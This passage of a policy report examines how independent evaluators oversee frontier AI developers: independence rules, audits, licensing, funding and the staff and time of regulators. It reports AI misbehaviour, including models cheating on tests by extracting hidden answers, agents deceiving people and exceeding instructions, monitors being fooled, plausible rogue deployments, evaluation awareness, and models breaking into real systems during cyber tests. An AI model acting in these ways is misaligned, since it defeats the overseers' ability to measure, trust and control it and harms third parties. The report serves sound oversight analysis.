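3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process.
4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would continue if they reached such conclusions.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

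The second condition would help with selection because a company would find it harder to choose several lenient evaluators than one, and disagreement between them would alert readers. The fourth matters because an evaluator can be honest only if it can afford to lose a client.

The rule on payment is too weak, however, because it forbids fees that depend on the findings but allows a company to pay a flat fee to an evaluator it has chosen. Gujarat's factories didn't need to write a desired result into a contract, because auditors knew they could lose next year's work if they reported a bad reading. Under the letter's rules, Accenture couldn't evaluate Anthropic, but only because the two companies have a joint business group.

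Many signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would get more work and more freedom under these conditions. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have no evaluation business to promote. But a letter cannot bind a company, and the people who wrote it want stronger means of enforcement.

Software could protect one part of an evaluator's independence, the secrecy of its test questions, without any new rule. If a company can see the questions, it can train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on a method that hides an evaluator's prompts from Google. The collaboration tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but published only the method, not the model's score. In an earlier demonstration in 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and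 UK AISI, using the old model GPT-2 and a five-row sample of questions. These methods could be valuable for secret tests on cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the company would still decide which model to connect.

### Audit levels and licences

Brundage and colleagues, whose institute AVERI launched in January 2026, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit has established. The lowest covers a time-limited examination of a particular system. At the highest, auditors would check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. A regulator, insurer or customer could then demand a particular level, and companies would have to distinguish a week of testing from a year of inspection.

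The highest levels require methods that don't exist yet, so the scheme is mostly aspirational. The levels also measure only how thorough an audit is, regardless of who chose the auditor. A developer could pass a demanding audit by a firm that got most of its income from that developer.

Accreditation is meant to address this problem and Desai's question about who audits the auditors. An outside body would check an evaluator's competence and conflicts of interest before the evaluator could work. But Gujarat's auditors already had the regulator's approval, and many still reported false readings. An accreditor would therefore have to repeat some of the evaluators' work, as the engineers did in the trial, and withdraw approval from those who did badly. Accreditation could also do harm if its requirements suited large consultancies and kept out small research groups such as METR.

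State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025, but it did not pass that year. As first drafted, the bill would have had the state's attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits over injury or damage caused by their models. The bill's supporters expected these organisations to have more expertise than a government agency and to update their standards faster than a legislature could.

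The reward for developers also creates the bill's main problem. A developer would look for the verifier most likely to certify it, and verifiers that wanted its business would have a reason to lower their standards. If they did, a weak certificate could protect the company and make it harder for an injured person to win compensation. The attorney general could revoke a verifier's licence, but would first have to notice that its standards had fallen, probably after someone had been hurt.

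The federal draft bill under which CAISI would license auditors avoids part of this problem, because frontier developers could not choose to go without an auditor. Licensing would work much better if the licensing body also assigned the auditors, because they would no longer compete to please developers.

### Pooled money and a right of access

A pooled fund would apply the Gujarat reform directly. Frontier developers would pay a compulsory levy, and a public body would hold the money, choose an evaluator for each assessment and pay it a fixed rate. An evaluator that criticised OpenAI would then be as likely to get another assignment as one that did not. Anthropic would find it hard to object in principle, because it thinks a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluators.

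Assigning evaluators is difficult because there are so few candidates. Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them at random to hundreds of factories, but only a handful of organisations have assessed a frontier developer from the inside, and they specialise in different risks. A random draw might send biosecurity experts to investigate whether a model deceives its developer. The public body would have to choose by expertise, from a short list that includes many people who have worked for or with the companies.

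Developers would also have a fair complaint if a body they didn't trust sent someone to read their training code. The EU's rules for appointing experts are a reasonable compromise, since a developer can object and give its reasons, but the Commission decides. Confidentiality rules and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival would address much of the remaining concern.

The body running the fund would have a lot of influence over evaluators. An American administration that shared Sacks's opinion of METR could leave METR off the list, and the White House has already removed one head of CAISI after four days. The fund would therefore need some protection from politics, such as fixed terms for its directors and published reasons for each appointment.

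A legal right of access would deal with the problem METR described in its pilot. If the law let evaluators return after a harsh report, they would have less reason to leave out a comparison or accept a doubtful redaction, and a company could not withdraw silently halfway through. The Commission has had this kind of right for the experts it appoints since August 2026. Proposals for a federal investigator of AI incidents are based on a similar right.

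A legal right of access would probably go to a public authority rather than to METR or Apollo, so evaluators would depend on officials to appoint them and let them publish. A company that has to admit evaluators may cooperate only as much as the law requires. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR's researchers far more than California says it obtained from the company by subpoena.

This is a good reason to keep voluntary assessments alongside a legal right of access. METR could keep working at Anthropic by agreement, while a regulator had the power to send in its own evaluators if the company ended the arrangement or refused to fix a serious problem. Anthropic would then have less to gain from asking METR to leave.

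## Do overseers have the staff, time and methods to keep up?

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over frontier models, including the power to send its own evaluators into a company, but only a small team to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff in late July, a few days before those powers took effect.

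Other counts from 2026 differ a little. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 31 July the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to the Associated Press story in WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These may be the unit's existing staff, since the number is close to the unit's size and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* still gave a figure of about 35 in August. If they were all new recruits, the unit roughly doubled. Dagens PS added that the job would probably take more than 150 people. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually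 Have?*.

Britain has more specialists than the United States. Its AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer reported in July that the institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, its US counterpart.

| Overseer | Staff | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit | 35 to just over 40 | Mid-2026 |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | June 2026 |
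| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's total | July 2026 |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Six | October 2026 |

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, a third of it from a loan. Its regular funding of $10 million had not changed for three years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The institute also lost its third head in about a year when Chris Fall resigned in July after three months as director, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. In November it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

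Pay is the main obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the AI Office advertised posts at $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. CAISI's entire 2026 budget would pay for 15 people at $1 million each. The European unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

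Overseers need fewer people than a developer employs, because checking a test takes less work than building a model, but they still have to read what the developer produces. When Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for escapes in July 2026, it had 141,006 test runs to review. Krell, the security executive who criticised the bank-examiner comparison, said in Global Security Mag that he expects METR's six staff at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some of them unread.

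### How long evaluators get

The time evaluators have with a model before its release varies widely. In 2025, UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards for about three months, from the first prototypes in May to the release of GPT-5 in August. In September 2026, the White House's request may have left UK AISI no time with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before they came out. Evaluators have more time when no launch depends on their work. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, and Apollo has four months at OpenAI.

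The public often cannot tell how rushed a particular test was. METR's (2026) summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests lists the model versions and documents OpenAI supplied, but not how many days METR had to use them. Evaluators could easily publish that number, and it would help readers judge how much to trust a test that found no problems.

These tests also show why overseers need time. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

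| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion was probably right, but METR had set out to measure the model's abilities independently and relied partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

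UK AISI has the same problem. Every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, so its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes a result. AISI warned that this slows its work, and that pressure to keep up with faster releases could make such checks difficult. An evaluator with only a week might have to choose between running more tests and checking whether the first ones were valid.

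### Risks that arise before release

More time for testing before a launch would not help with dangers that arise earlier. In January 2025 METR compared release testing to crash tests for cars and trials of medical devices, which suit products that mainly endanger their users. It thought powerful AI was more like a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory must secure long before selling any product. A few employees could secretly misuse a model, or the model could pursue its own goals during training. METR still considered release testing necessary because it can prevent harm by customers.

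METR's work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 provided some evidence for this argument. METR found that the AI agents these companies used internally plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

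METR also reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The companies' monitoring caught many cases, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring system by acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had the advantage of planning in private. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

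The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 exposed the gap more clearly. A research model carried out most of the attack, and no test tied to a release would have covered it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had just evaluated. On 26 June METR wrote that OpenAI's record of catching and reporting that model's lesser misbehaviour was a reassuring sign that the company would also catch catastrophic misalignment. Less than a month later, OpenAI took a week to notice the attack.

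METR's reassurance looks too generous in hindsight, although it concerned a model's general tendencies, not how fast OpenAI would respond to an attack. METR's warning in the same document has held up better. It said that a traditional test before release cannot show whether models are merely learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

### When a model recognises a test

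Models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have detected the test and changed its behaviour. Bad behaviour is usually more informative, although an artificial scenario can provoke that too.

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The result was better than for Opus 4.5, but the company cautioned that the model could often distinguish a test from real use without saying so. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, expects such remarks to peak when a model is capable enough to notice a test but not to keep quiet about it. A falling rate could therefore mean that the model notices fewer tests, or that it mentions fewer of those it notices.

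METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Evaluators can respond by relying less on staged tests, as METR did in its assessment of the four companies. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. It drew more on incidents from the companies' own work, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. But only the developers can supply most records of these incidents.

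AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

### When the test does the damage

Testing a model without its safeguards is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

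All three involved test environments from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
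- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

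Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, which is the opposite of the mistake evaluators usually worry about. Early in its written reasoning, it recognised that uploading the software would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. A model that is good at spotting tests can also mistake the real world for one and do things it would otherwise have refused to do.

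Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is fair for the research model and mostly fair for Mythos 5, though Anthropic admits that it would not want a model to go to the lengths Mythos did. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on each time. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, but describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

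The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two organisations it had reached by the end of that month had not noticed anything. Anthropic said outside partners offered more varied tests than it could build alone, but here the partnership also created a gap, because neither side had properly checked the internet connection. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers, and planned a review by METR.

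Government testers face the same danger. UK AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute acknowledged that it could have worked against weaker defences.

The evaluator METR is an attractive target for attackers because it holds credentials for unreleased models and sometimes confidential details of how companies train them. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone had stolen a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. One of its researchers had stored the key on a personal server, and a faulty AI-written application had left the server open to the internet.

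METR missed the theft partly because its own tests use so much computing that heavy use looked normal. The developer had also provided the credits free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it and could not set a spending limit.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, apparently hoping to get into frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished test data accessible, including some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had found the flaw or reached sensitive information in either incident.

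METR called both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and paid outside specialists to attack its defences. But the incidents give developers some reason to worry about sharing secrets with evaluators. A small group that wants access like METR's will need similar protection, which it may struggle to afford.

### Ways to catch up

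Governments can borrow experts they cannot afford to hire permanently. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary jobs. Temporary posts are probably the fastest way to get people who know how frontier models work. But people who expect to return to a developer have a conflict of interest, so academics and staff from evaluation groups would be safer choices to judge a particular company.

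Shared tools reduce duplicated work among overseers. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute began releasing more of the software behind its evaluations, building on Inspect. METR has released Hawk, its system for running very large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. In October, the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks developed with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Common tools make results easier to compare, but if all institutes use the same test, they will all miss whatever its designers overlooked.

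AI can read far more transcripts than people can. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to search transcripts for cheating, and has revised it several times to reduce false alarms. UK AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had found, but still treats its counts as minimums because it may miss some. The investigators at OpenAI also relied on AI to read most of their material, and found serious mistakes in its work. AI is useful for choosing which transcripts a person should study, but much less reliable for showing that the rest contain nothing important.

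METR favors assessing whole companies at regular intervals over concentrating on each new model. It published six evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025 but only two between January and September 2026, while it put more effort into studying companies. Regular assessments can cover models that are never released to the public, and evaluators don't have to finish in time for a launch. The company would need to tell evaluators about major changes between assessments.

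Staffing looks manageable for assessments as narrow as METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That took roughly 28 person-weeks, so doing the same at four companies twice a year would take about five people. Covering security, biological weapons and the reliability of monitoring as well would take several times as many people, with different skills.

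According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. She thinks this access is necessary but not enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She wants developers to disclose these choices using a common public classification, but would not require them to make particular choices. A small team would benefit more than a large one, because it could go straight to the decisions it doubted instead of searching thousands of documents to find out who had made them.
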